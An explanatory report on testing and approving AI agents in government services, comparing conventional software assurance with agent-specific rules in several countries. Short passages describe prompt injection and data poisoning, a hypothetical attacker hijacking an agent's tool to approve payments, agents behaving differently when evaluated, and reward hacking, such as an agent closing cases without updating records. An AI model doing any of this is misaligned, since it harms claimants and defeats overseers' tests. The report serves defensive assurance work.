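# Assuring, testing and security-validating AI agents in public-sector digital services

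## What an AI agent in a public service is, and how conventional software is assured

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. A language model is a statistical model, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates its output a fragment at a time. Several governments are using or trialling agents. Their existing methods for testing, securing and approving the software behind public services were developed for conventional software. Programmers set the behaviour of that software in written code and rules, so the same input and state normally give the same result. Anyone approving an agent needs to know which of these methods still work and where they need additions.

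People often use the terms "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" loosely. Testing produces evidence about the whole system, while evaluation judges the model's performance. Assurance is the justified confidence that results, and a team can run any number of tests without achieving it.

### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, lists the parts of an AI agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The list should also include instructions, the standing text in which developers set the goal and its limits.

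These parts work in a loop. Ordinary code combines the instructions, the details of the case and anything useful from memory into one long text and passes it to the model. The model outputs either a message or a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as reading a record, changing it or sending a letter. The code carries out the call, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as finished or the code reaches a limit. The model can act on a database, or anything else, only through a tool, which is usually conventional software with permissions that somebody set.

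Suppose that a benefits agency uses an agent to handle the 200,000 changes of address it receives each year. A claimant writes a message ("I moved in with my sister on the 3rd") and uploads a letter as proof. The agent reads both, checks and updates the claimant's record, uses a rules engine to recalculate the payment, and writes to the claimant with the outcome. An address may affect how much housing support a person gets, and it determines where the agency's letters go, so a mistake can cut a payment or send a claimant's private information to someone else. An error in one case in a thousand would mean 200 such mistakes a year.

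Neither the rules engine in the example nor a predictive model is an agent. The rules engine returns the same amount every time for a given household, rent and address, and an auditor can trace that amount to a written rule. A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and returns a score or a category. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses machine-learning models to spot anomalies in tax returns, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. An anomaly flag has no effect until a person or another system acts on it.

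A question-answering chatbot is closer to an agent, because it also contains a language model. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the chatbot in the UK government's mobile app as a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which software finds relevant passages of published guidance and the model composes an answer from them. Even a chatbot like this takes a lot of testing. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions while the team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. An agent's wrong tool call may already have changed something, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer about housing support leaves the record unchanged and gives the claimant or an official a chance to notice the error before anything changes.

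At a November debate reported by MeriTalk, Amy Gleason, administrator of the US DOGE Service, explained the difference by asking whether the chatbot is there to answer questions about refunds or to get a valid refund processed. One product can move from answering to acting. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service team said it was exploring simple transactions inside the chatbot, and in *GOV.UK app*, Cummings (2026) still described agentic features as under exploration.

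### Government agents in 2026

The British team named Diia.AI, the assistant on Ukraine's public services portal, as its inspiration. Diia.AI issues income certificates on request. It later added residency certificates for adults and children, and notices of traffic fines with a payment link, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026). By March 2026, before that expansion, more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates per hundred users, so most people presumably came for advice.

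The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) partly describes how the system is built. It uses a version of Google's Gemini model further trained on material from Ukraine's digital services, a filter blocks suspicious queries, and registry data is held apart from the cloud. The ministry calls the system an agent and still labels it an open beta. The ministry's announcement does not make clear whether the model plans each step or only recognises a request and starts a fixed procedure. An assurer would want to know which, because conventional code would determine most of the behaviour in a fixed procedure.

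The IRS has a narrower pilot. After its existing models flag a return, the agent is meant to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee, who makes the judgement. Jim Clifford, FedScoop's source at the agency, had no deployment date.

Germany's federal Agentic AI Hub ran 20 pilots in 19 municipalities between March and June 2026, according to Haufe's *Agentic AI Hub-Pilotprojekt des Bundes*. In Frankfurt and Düsseldorf, a product called Forml checks completeness and income in applications for housing entitlement certificates before a caseworker takes them up. Not all the pilots use agents as defined above. One uses process mining, which analyses how work moves through an office. Early in the programme, the federal digital ministry offered no evidence that the tools relieve staff when the news site Netzpolitik asked for it, as *Maschinen sollen Papierkram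 erledigen* recounts. Haufe has since reported that processing times for complex applications fell by more than 90 per cent. Faster processing does not show that the checks are correct, however, and wrongly finding an application incomplete harms the applicant more than the office.

None of these agents has as much freedom as the invented address-change agent, which changes a record that affects a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* describes an agent on the agency's staff platform that prepares, summarises and circulates meeting minutes, which is fairly close to that advice. The address-change agent is at or beyond the limit of the advice, but it is plausible. The UK Government's *AI helpers could coach people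 into careers and help them move home* proposed in August 2025 that an agent might update the address on a digital driving licence when someone moves, with a national rollout possible from late 2027 if the trials succeed.

### How conventional software earns approval

Suppose the benefits agency also has an older web form for the same task. The claimant signs in, types the new address into labelled boxes, picks a date and submits the form. The form goes through roughly the following steps before approval, though modern teams repeat and overlap many of them.

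Work starts with requirements, which are statements precise enough to check, such as "the new rate applies from the date of the move". They define what counts as correct. If a requirement is wrong, the software can pass every test and still pay people the wrong amount.

Programmers then write unit tests, each of which gives one small piece of code a known input and compares the output with the expected one. A unit test might check that the postcode checker rejects a postcode with a missing digit. Integration tests check that the pieces work together, for example that the form passes the address to the record system unchanged and that the rules engine receives the right household in a format it can use. Teams rerun both kinds of test after each change, as regression tests, to check that what worked before still works, but the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

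Accessibility testing combines automated checks with trials by people who use screen readers, keyboards or magnifiers, to find out whether disabled people can complete the task. Its findings tend to be very specific. In its accessibility statement of March 2026, the government admitted that Android users with an external keyboard could not select individual links inside the chatbot's responses, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. In load testing, engineers send the service as much simulated traffic as they expect on its busiest day and see whether it keeps running and how much it slows down.

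A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It shows what skilled testers could find in the time and with the access they had, so a clean report is encouraging but does not prove that the system cannot be broken into.

Operational acceptance checks whether the people who will run the software can restore a backup, notice that the rules engine has stopped responding, and return to the previous release at two in the morning. A service whose software has passed every earlier test can still fail this one if nobody has trained the night shift.

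The last step produces a decision but no new test results. In the UK, a panel may assess the service against the Service Standard, the government's published criteria for a good service. In US federal agencies, a named official grants an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the system's security risk before it goes live. These decision-makers have seldom run any of the tests themselves and rely on the people who did.

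Governments still apply this sequence to AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) requires teams that build AI services to follow the Service Standard and the government's Secure by Design principles. It also calls for full testing before deployment and continued checks once the product is live. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agent security handled within existing cyber security frameworks, because they regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. This is clearly right for the agent's tools, since the record system behind the address-change agent needs the same unit tests and penetration test as the one behind the web form.

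### Five working assumptions

These steps depend on five assumptions that testers rarely need to state: repeating a test gives the same result, a team can specify the inputs, instructions are separate from data, a release stays fixed until someone changes it, and the system does not react to being tested. Large conventional systems sometimes violate each of these, so a fair comparison with AI agents has to start by acknowledging that.

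A unit test is useful because a pass today predicts a pass tomorrow. Even in conventional systems, this prediction sometimes fails. Two requests that arrive at almost the same moment can finish in either order, a slow network can cause a timeout, and big test suites commonly include a few "flaky" tests that occasionally fail with no change to the code. Engineers treat such variation as a defect and can often find its cause. In an agent, variation is part of the design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that prompts which appear identical can lead to different actions, partly because the model's output involves chance and partly because the surrounding context changes. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, so testers need to distinguish a case, which is one test situation, from a run, which is one attempt by the agent at that case.

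The web form has perhaps eight boxes, and a tester can list what might go into each. Even so, old records turn up with two surnames in one field, and users do things in an order that nobody tried. In Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system whose figures helped to convict hundreds of branch managers, one bug appeared only when a branch followed certain steps while closing its accounts. The agent's range of possible inputs is far larger, because a claimant can write any message and upload any letter. Its goal is also loosely defined. "I'm at my sister's, but keep sending post to Mum's" may or may not be a change of address, and a requirement written for the form does not determine which.

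Software has a long history of failing to keep instructions separate from data. For more than 25 years, attackers have used SQL injection, in which they type database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the typed text to the database in a way that stops the database from treating it as a command. Language models have no equally firm barrier, because the developers' instructions, the claimant's message and the uploaded letter all reach the model as text to interpret. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a document.

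The software behind a public service seldom stays exactly as it was when an official approved it. Cloud suppliers patch their servers, browsers update themselves, and the address directory behind a web form gets new entries. Most of these changes don't affect the form's own logic. In an agent, however, a change of model can alter every judgement the system makes. Its memory, reference documents and tools can also change after approval; the Australian guidance mentions tools that load new software packages while running. Some changes are more deliberate. Users of Diia.AI mark its responses as effective or ineffective, and according to the OECD that feedback goes into fine-tuning, which means further training of the model. This may well improve the service, but the system answering people a few months later may differ from the one testers examined.

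Conventional software can be written to behave better when it is being tested, though few testers of a benefits form would check for this. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with code that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Engineers at the company had put that code there, and investigators could look for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, which could happen without anyone writing code for it. They do not say how often this happens, so its frequency for a clerical agent in a benefits office remains unknown. Tests that use an obviously fictitious claimant are unlikely to settle the question, because the agent might recognise them as tests.

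## How existing government rules apply to agents

Anyone approving the address-change agent already has rules for the older web form, but government bodies seem to disagree about whether those rules are enough for the agent. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to handle agent security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. A year earlier the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists from several departments, seemed to take the opposite position. Its chair set out the community's framework in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), on the premise that testing AI differs from testing traditional software and needs new methods, language and standards.

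### The argument for a single regime

The security agencies classify AI systems as IT systems because they run on software and hardware, work over networks and exchange data with other digital services. An agent therefore faces many of the same threats as those services, and organisations can protect it with established principles such as layered defences, identity and access control, continuous monitoring and incident response. The agencies add that AI and non-AI risks become less distinct as organisations build AI into more of their work.

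Because the model acts only through tools, conventional software can also stop some of its mistakes. For example, if the record system accepts changes only for the claimant whose case is open, it will reject a request to change anyone else's record, whether the request results from a model error, a clerk's error or an attack. A tester can confirm this with an ordinary integration test, without understanding how the model works.

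A separate regime for agents could also leave gaps, because each approval team might assume that the other had checked for a fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented example in which an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Staff check these permissions only when the agent first goes live. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work. A team that assessed only the model might miss the faults, which were excessive access and a badly protected component. Security teams have been finding both in conventional systems for decades.

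Existing regimes also have the authority to stop a launch, which a new discipline for agents would lack at first. According to the Department for Education's *Service assessments*, the Cabinet Office approves spending on a service on condition that it is assessed against the UK's Service Standard.

### Where conventional checks run out

Boban argues that AI should be treated differently because it behaves probabilistically, learns from data that may shift, and may act autonomously or opaquely. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post introducing the framework, adds that an AI system may work well in a lab and then fail in real conditions.

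These reasons matter most for mistakes that access controls cannot catch. For example, a claimant may be staying at her sister's but want her post sent to her mother's. The agent opens the right case, has permission to change the record, and saves the wrong address for her letters. The record system accepts the change as a valid request from an authorised user, so the agency could send her private letters to the wrong house even with every security control working properly.

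Boban's claim is too broad, however. The framework counts rule-based systems as AI but treats them as largely predictable and calls for near-certainty about each rule, as testers always have. It also keeps many conventional practices, including penetration tests, accessibility audits, operational acceptance and a final check of user journeys once the software is in its live environment.

The security agencies consider conventional tests insufficient for agents. They recommend more thorough evaluation than for language models alone, along with penetration tests and red teaming aimed specifically at agents' behaviour. Red teaming is authorised adversarial testing of how a system behaves, including attempts to make an agent misuse its access. The agencies also say that analysing each component separately is not enough, because risks often arise from how the components interact. They acknowledge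 that existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording or from one scenario to another, and that they reproduce real conditions only in part. In the agencies' view, these limitations can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

The two documents conflict much less than they appear to, because the agencies mainly address who should be responsible for an agent's security and under which framework, while the testers address which tests to run. A government can keep a single approval route and add new tests to it without contradicting either document.

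The remaining disagreement is over performance thresholds, where the call for new standards has its best support. A conventional requirement usually ends in a pass or a fail, whereas Boban describes the evidence about an agent as statistical confidence that its performance exceeds some threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, and security frameworks were not designed for setting limits such as how many wrong addresses a benefits agency may tolerate.

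Neither document is binding. The security agencies describe their material as general guidance, so each organisation decides for itself whether to follow even their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. An assurer has to look at national rules to find out what a government agency must do, and the legal status of a national document can be harder to establish than its contents.

### United Kingdom

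The British government's guidance *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* requires services that use AI to meet the same standards as services that use other technology. Teams must also consult a security professional and explain to users how AI might affect their data or the outcome they receive. They may use AI only where they have evidence that users need it, and they should be ready to switch it off.

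The address-change agent would need an assessment if a central government department ran it. *Check if you need to meet the Service Standard or get an assessment* makes assessment compulsory for central government's transactional services, which include any service where people submit personal information that changes a government record. A cross-government panel assesses services likely to handle more than 100,000 transactions a year, and the agent would handle 200,000. A department's own panel would normally assess a smaller service used only by that department. A council running the same agent could ask for a peer review but would not have to get an assessment, even though councils also run services that affect people's homes and income.

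The Department for Education holds assessments at the end of three phases: alpha, when a team tries out possible solutions, then private beta and public beta, when real users try the service. That timetable suits software that stays much the same between releases. *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (Government Digital Service, 2026) accepts that people associate the standard closely with assessment at delivery stages and less with continuous improvement. It sets out plans to turn the standard into a "living system" covering a service's whole life. This would suit agents better, since a supplier can change the model between assessments. The work is at an early stage, and the current standard remains the baseline.

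#### The testing framework

Boban's framework supplies much of the detail that a service assessment lacks. Some of its 11 principles are familiar, such as building quality in from the start and measuring performance under load. Under the less familiar ones, teams should test a system's autonomy during long unattended operation, retest whenever a model or its data changes, look for unintended behaviour, and check that the system fails safely. Testing should be more rigorous where the possible harm is greater, so a tool for correcting typing errors gets lighter checks than one that helps determine someone's legal rights.

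The framework spreads this work across seven phases: planning, data preparation, model development, validation, operational readiness, deployment and monitoring. A department that buys its model from a supplier will have little to do during model development, because it does not train the model. It can still define acceptable error rates during planning and check them during validation.

Nine modules describe the tests, covering data and inputs, functionality, bias and fairness, explanation and transparency, robustness against attack, performance, integration with other systems, user acceptance and ethical review, and monitoring after release. Teams choose modules according to the type of system and the risk. For the address-change agent, the functionality module would test whether it picks the right date of move, and the integration module would test whether that date reaches the rules engine.

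The entries on agents focus on whether autonomous behaviour is safe, how the agent copes with new situations, whether people can override it, and whether it engages in reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Boban illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that should clean the floor, not exploit the scoring by sitting near its charging dock. In an office, an address-change agent whose instructions stress closing cases quickly might close difficult ones without updating the record. It would still score well on a test that counted only closed cases.

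Boban describes the framework as a living tool that departments can adapt, not a checklist or rigid standard. It is also meant to help establish a minimum baseline for AI that affects the public, but following that baseline is voluntary and the framework has no means of enforcing it. An assessor could reasonably ask why a team left out a module, and the team would be formally correct to answer that the module is optional.

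#### The reference operating model

A more demanding British document appeared in May 2026. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, from R1 for low-consequence work, such as searching non-personal content, to R4 for decisions with legal or safety consequences and services for vulnerable people. It sets seven "mandatory" commitments for every live AI service:

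- a named senior owner and a recorded risk tier
- completed privacy and equality assessments
- a public transparency record, except at R1
- tested means for people to override or stop the system
- a monitoring plan with thresholds set before launch
- evidence that different groups can use the service
- a single file of evidence and decisions

The model also attaches evidence about AI to each of the Service Standard's 14 points. Prompt-injection tests, for example, go under the existing point on security and privacy. The related Central Digital and Data Office's *Service Assessment Questions* similarly includes a question under that point about threats such as prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. The panel and the 14 points stay the same while the questions change, which puts the single-regime argument into practice.

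The document also tries to set the thresholds that security frameworks lack. It requires at least 92 per cent task accuracy at tier R3, which covers eligibility and benefits triage, and 95 per cent at R4. Those figures look far too low for an agent that acts. If the address-change agent only met the minimum accuracy in service, it would get 16,000 of its 200,000 cases wrong each year at R3, or 10,000 at R4. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean 200 wrong cases. An accuracy of 92 per cent may be tolerable in a tool if a caseworker checks every suggestion it makes. Departments may set stricter figures, and would need to for the address-change agent.

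Its rules on change fit agents better. If a supplier changes the model behind an R3 service, the team should pause the affected work and revalidate it by repeating enough of the assurance work to justify continued use. At R4, the service halts until its senior owner signs it off. A team can follow these rules only if the supplier discloses the change.

For now, none of this binds a department, despite the word "mandatory". The Central Digital and Data Office's parent page, *AI Technology Enablement*, says it is an alpha version, not an official GOV.UK page, and is to be used only for developing content for future publication. A team may use the operating model's ideas, but it should not tell a panel that meeting the seven commitments means complying with government policy.

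### Australia

Australia has the most detailed government standard for agents of the countries discussed here, though its use of the word "must" is also the most confusing. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on digital policy and standards, announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum extends an existing AI standard, all of which still applies.

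The addendum has eight statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8, which the Digital Transformation Agency ties to particular risks. They cover:

- AGT.1: governance, including human accountability for an agent's decisions
- AGT.2: what an agent keeps in memory, and for how long
- AGT.3: the design of the workflow, with defined decision points and approvals
- AGT.4: the routing of tasks and data between agents
- AGT.5: the choice of agent types, models and technologies
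- AGT.6: evaluation
- AGT.7: tools and the protocols through which agents use them
- AGT.8: monitoring

The addendum relies on an existing statement in the main standard to cover switching an agent off at the end of its life. It evidently treats agents as an extension of the AI systems that agencies already had to manage.

AGT.6, the statement that matters most to a tester, calls for tests with unexpected inputs, measurement of how often each agent completes its tasks, and periodic revalidation. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests comparing an agent's results with a "ground truth" set of cases for which people have already established the right answers. Further criteria cover the agent's tools, surroundings and memory. All of them are listed under "Agencies must".

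This is worded as a requirement. The page on AGT.4 is stricter. There, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies not to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data is fit for the agent's level of autonomy. But the agency introduces the addendum as "best practice guidance", while also expecting agencies that explore or use agents to apply it.

The main standard resolves most of the contradiction. In it, the Digital Transformation Agency explains that agencies must satisfy a "required" criterion to meet the standard, and that agencies which adopt the standard are accountable for meeting it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) encouraged agencies to begin applying the standard when it came out, which suggests that adopting it is not a legal duty. "Must" therefore states what an agency has to do to meet the standard, but does not by itself compel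 an agency to adopt it. An agency that ignored AGT.6 would still fall short of a clear official expectation, and it might also break another rule, because the required criteria draw on legislation and policies that bind agencies separately.

The binding document is the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and is mandatory for all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Australian government. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

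The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check whether a proposed use falls within the policy and, if it does, to complete an impact assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. They must then monitor the system and recheck the assessment after any material change in scope, usage or operation, though the wording for changes made by a vendor is "should" rather than "must". A high-risk use also needs oversight by a board or senior executive, a report to the Digital Transformation Agency and a review at least every 12 months.

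These duties take effect in stages. The first new mandatory requirement applies from 15 June 2026 and the rest from December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses that they have not yet assessed. An Australian benefits agency launching the address-change agent would be required to assess the agent's impact, but the detailed instructions for testing it would come from a standard that the agency had chosen, or felt expected, to adopt. The agency could therefore complete the assessment on time after fairly weak testing.

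### United States

American federal agencies already work under a regime close to the single one that the security agencies recommend. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires them to protect their systems, and federal standards require them to choose safeguards from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency rates the harm that a failure could cause as low, moderate or high, takes the matching set of controls, adapts it and has assessors check the result. An official then decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate. Systems that use a language model are not exempt, so the address-change agent would need authorisation just as the web form did.

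Many of the controls suit an agent with little change. Least privilege, which means giving a user or system only the access its task needs, limits the damage an agent can do, just as it does for a clerk. Controls on logging and system changes apply equally well. The input validation control is less suitable, because it has agencies check properties of the input such as length, range and format, and a letter of ordinary length and format can still contain a prompt injection. The catalogue's standard selection includes penetration testing only for high-impact systems, so an agency that rated the benefits service as moderate-impact would have to add the test itself.

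NIST plans to address such problems with control overlays, which adapt controls from the general catalogue to one kind of system. Its August 2025 plan included one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. In October 2026 the project page still listed both as planned, and the only material available was an outline for predictive AI. Until the agent overlays appear, each agency and its assessors have to work out how controls such as input validation apply to an agent, and agencies may well reach different answers.

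The project page now also uses the phrase "Super Intelligence", apparently following the White House's recent vocabulary. Researchers normally use that term for a system far more capable than people in almost every field. A clerical agent is not such a system, but the project is still relevant to agencies that use one. The new label does not change agencies' duties, which come from the statute and the federal standards.

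Separate rules cover whether an agent reaches the right result, since security controls provide little evidence of that. The Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. An agency without access to a supplier's model can test it by sending it cases and examining the outputs. Senior officials may waive a practice if they give reasons.

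Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on the effect of its output, and agents have no separate category. The address-change agent is probably high-impact if the date it records determines a claimant's housing support. An agent that only summarises letters for a caseworker might not be, although a caseworker who never opens the letters is in practice relying on the agent.

FedRAMP, which applies to cloud services, is the federal programme that assesses the security of a cloud product once so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. If the agent's model runs on a FedRAMP-authorised service, the agency does not need to inspect the supplier's data centre again. The agency still has to authorise its own use of the product. The FedRAMP evidence does not cover the agency's own instructions, tools and permissions, or the accuracy of the agent's work, such as whether it gets claimants' addresses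 right.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest rules depend on what a system is used for. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Such a system can be exempt from this classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or behaviour.

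Whether the address-change agent qualifies for the exemption depends largely on its design. If it only extracted the new address and the date of the move for an official to check, the agency would have a fair case for the exemption. If it saved the date itself and triggered a recalculation, the case would be much weaker, since a wrong date could reduce someone's benefit. The housing product in the German pilots is closer to borderline. Checking that an application is complete looks like preparation, but checking the applicant's income comes close to evaluating eligibility, even though a caseworker takes over afterwards.

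Before putting a high-risk system into service, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Probabilistic thresholds allow for agents that do not give the same answer every time, and setting them before the test means the provider cannot choose them to fit the results. The Act also requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cyber security, including measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It gives no figure for acceptable accuracy, so the provider has to choose one and justify it.

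For systems that deal with benefits, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment without an outside body. A public authority that builds its own agent therefore assesses a system that it also uses. It must also assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and a change of model could count as such a modification unless the provider had planned and assessed it at the start.

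These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency launching a benefits agent in early 2027 would not yet have to run the Act's tests, but it would still have to comply with data protection law, including the limits on decisions based solely on automated processing. It would also be unwise to build a system that might need rebuilding by the end of that year.

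### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses any organisation that deploys agents, public or private. It recommends limiting risk before deployment, keeping people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and equipping users to act responsibly. For testing, it recommends examining whole tasks as well as final answers, and repeating tests because an agent's behaviour varies. Assurers can use its methods, but a government would have to write them into policy or contract terms to make them binding.

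Canada has issued new guidance on agents, and an older binding directive may also apply to them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* argues that agents need governance beyond the existing guide on generative AI, while staying fully aligned with that guide's principles. It also tells departments to consult on whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. That directive sets mandatory requirements for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, so calling a system an "agent" does not exempt it.

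### Conventional activities and the rules for agents

The table shows how the rules treat each of the web form's assurance steps when the system is an agent. "Binding" means binding on the bodies and uses within a rule's scope. The AI Act's entries apply only to high-risk systems, and for public benefits they apply from December 2027.

| Conventional activity | Rules that keep it | Rules that extend it | Rules that add something |
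|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | UK Service Standard: start from users' needs (binding) | Digital Transformation Agency, AGT.3: goals and success criteria for the agent's workflow (best practice) | Central Digital and Data Office: minimum accuracy by risk tier (draft). AI Act: thresholds set before testing (binding) |
| Unit and integration tests | Boban: tests of the whole system and its connections (voluntary) | Digital Transformation Agency, AGT.6: whether the agent chooses and uses tools correctly (best practice) | Boban: tests for reward hacking (voluntary) |
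| Regression tests after a change | SP 800-53: control over changes (binding) | Boban: retesting when a model or its data changes (voluntary) | Central Digital and Data Office: a pause at R3 when a supplier changes the model (draft) |
| Accessibility testing | UK Service Standard (binding) | Central Digital and Data Office: trials covering dialects, accents and low digital confidence (draft) | Nothing specific to agents |
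| Load testing | Boban: speed and capacity (voluntary) | Digital Transformation Agency, AGT.6: efficiency as tasks become more complex (best practice) | Australian Signals Directorate: limits on an agent's use of resources (guidance) |
| Penetration test | SP 800-53: standard for high-impact systems (binding) | Australian Signals Directorate: tests aimed at agents' behaviour (guidance) | Central Digital and Data Office: prompt-injection tests at R3 (draft). AI Act: protection against data poisoning (binding) |
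| Operational acceptance | Boban: alerts, failover and audit logs (voluntary) | Boban: override, emergency stop and reversal of actions (voluntary) | M-25-21: training for the people who oversee high-impact AI (binding) |
| Approval decision | UK service assessment and US authorisation to operate (binding) | Digital Transformation Agency: impact assessment before deployment (binding) | AI Act: conformity assessment and fundamental rights assessment (binding) |

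## Deciding what the agent may do

National rules name the assurance activities an agency must carry out, but they mostly let the agency decide how much evidence is enough. The amount needed depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which the agency largely determines when it decides what the agent may do. If the address-change agent can only draft updates for a caseworker, a bad run puts one wrong address in front of someone who may notice it. An agent that can write to any record in the benefits system could redirect thousands of people's letters in one bad run, so it would need far more testing, even if the model and its error rate were the same.

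Deciding what the agent may do comes before test design, because testers can't write realistic cases until they know which tools the agent has. Adding a tool later makes some of their results out of date.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. This slightly overstates their role. Privileges limit how much harm an agent can do, but the chance of it doing that much harm also depends on the model, the cases and any attackers. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the voluntary framework for agents, names three factors: the scope of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's autonomy. A team can settle all three on paper before testing.

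### Whether the task needs an agent

The Government of Canada advises departments to consider an agent only when they have clear outcomes, explicit decision boundaries, a designated accountable person, and risks they can test and monitor. A department that meets these conditions may still not need an agent. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is voluntary for agencies in New South Wales, has a ten-item checklist for judging the need, including free-text input, unpredictable paths and high volume. Under this guidance, an agency that ticks few boxes should consider simpler automation or a chatbot.

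Counting ticks is a poor way to decide whether the address-change task suits an agent, though it might earn five or six. High volume favours an agent, but the web form can handle it too, and volume also multiplies any mistakes. Free-text input also favours an agent, but the agency created that need by inviting claimants to write a message. ITPro's *Government releases guide for AI use in the public sector* quotes an older British guide's warning that "simpler solutions may be more effective and less expensive". The older guide's example compares software that reads passport scans with a digital form that people fill in themselves.

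Sometimes the best option is to remove the work, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering for low-value processes. For example, if another government register already holds the claimant's new address, the agency may not need the letter of proof, or a clerk or model to read it.

The agency could also keep the form for simple moves. Suppose the form handles 170,000 of the 200,000 cases and the agent handles the other 30,000. At one error in a thousand, the agent would make 30 mistakes a year instead of 200. Its error rate would probably be higher, because the remaining cases are the awkward ones, but even at five times that rate it would make only 150.

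The comparison should include the cost of assurance. Digital NSW considers standard change control sufficient for automation that follows fixed rules, whereas an autonomous agent needs monitoring while it runs, checks for bias and triggers that shut it off. There is still a reasonable case for the agent, because some people struggle with forms and the web form has no box for someone who is staying with their sister but wants their post to keep going to their mother's address.

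### The authority statement

An authority statement lists what an agent can reach, what it can change and what it may do without asking. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist and consultant, proposed that every federal agent should come with one in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece published in September 2026. For the address-change agent, the statement might look like this:

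| Item | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Data read | Read the claimant's message, uploaded letter and household record in the open case |
| Records changed | Change the address and date of move in that case, but not bank details |
| Credentials (the keys with which software proves its identity) | Use its own identity, with a key that works for one case and expires within the hour |
| Network reach | Connect to the record system, the address directory and the model's host, and to nothing else |
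| Code execution | None |
| External messages | Send one letter per case, using an approved template |
| Actions without approval | Save the address, start a recalculation and send the letter |

Digital NSW suggests that the statement of what the agent may do should also list the actions that need a person's approval and those that only people may take, such as deciding that a claimant has committed fraud. It advises agencies to lock these limits so that the agent cannot change them. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to name the person accountable for the agent's decisions, and the statement is a convenient place to do so. The Government of Canada wants users to see a short, plain-language list of what the agent can and cannot do.

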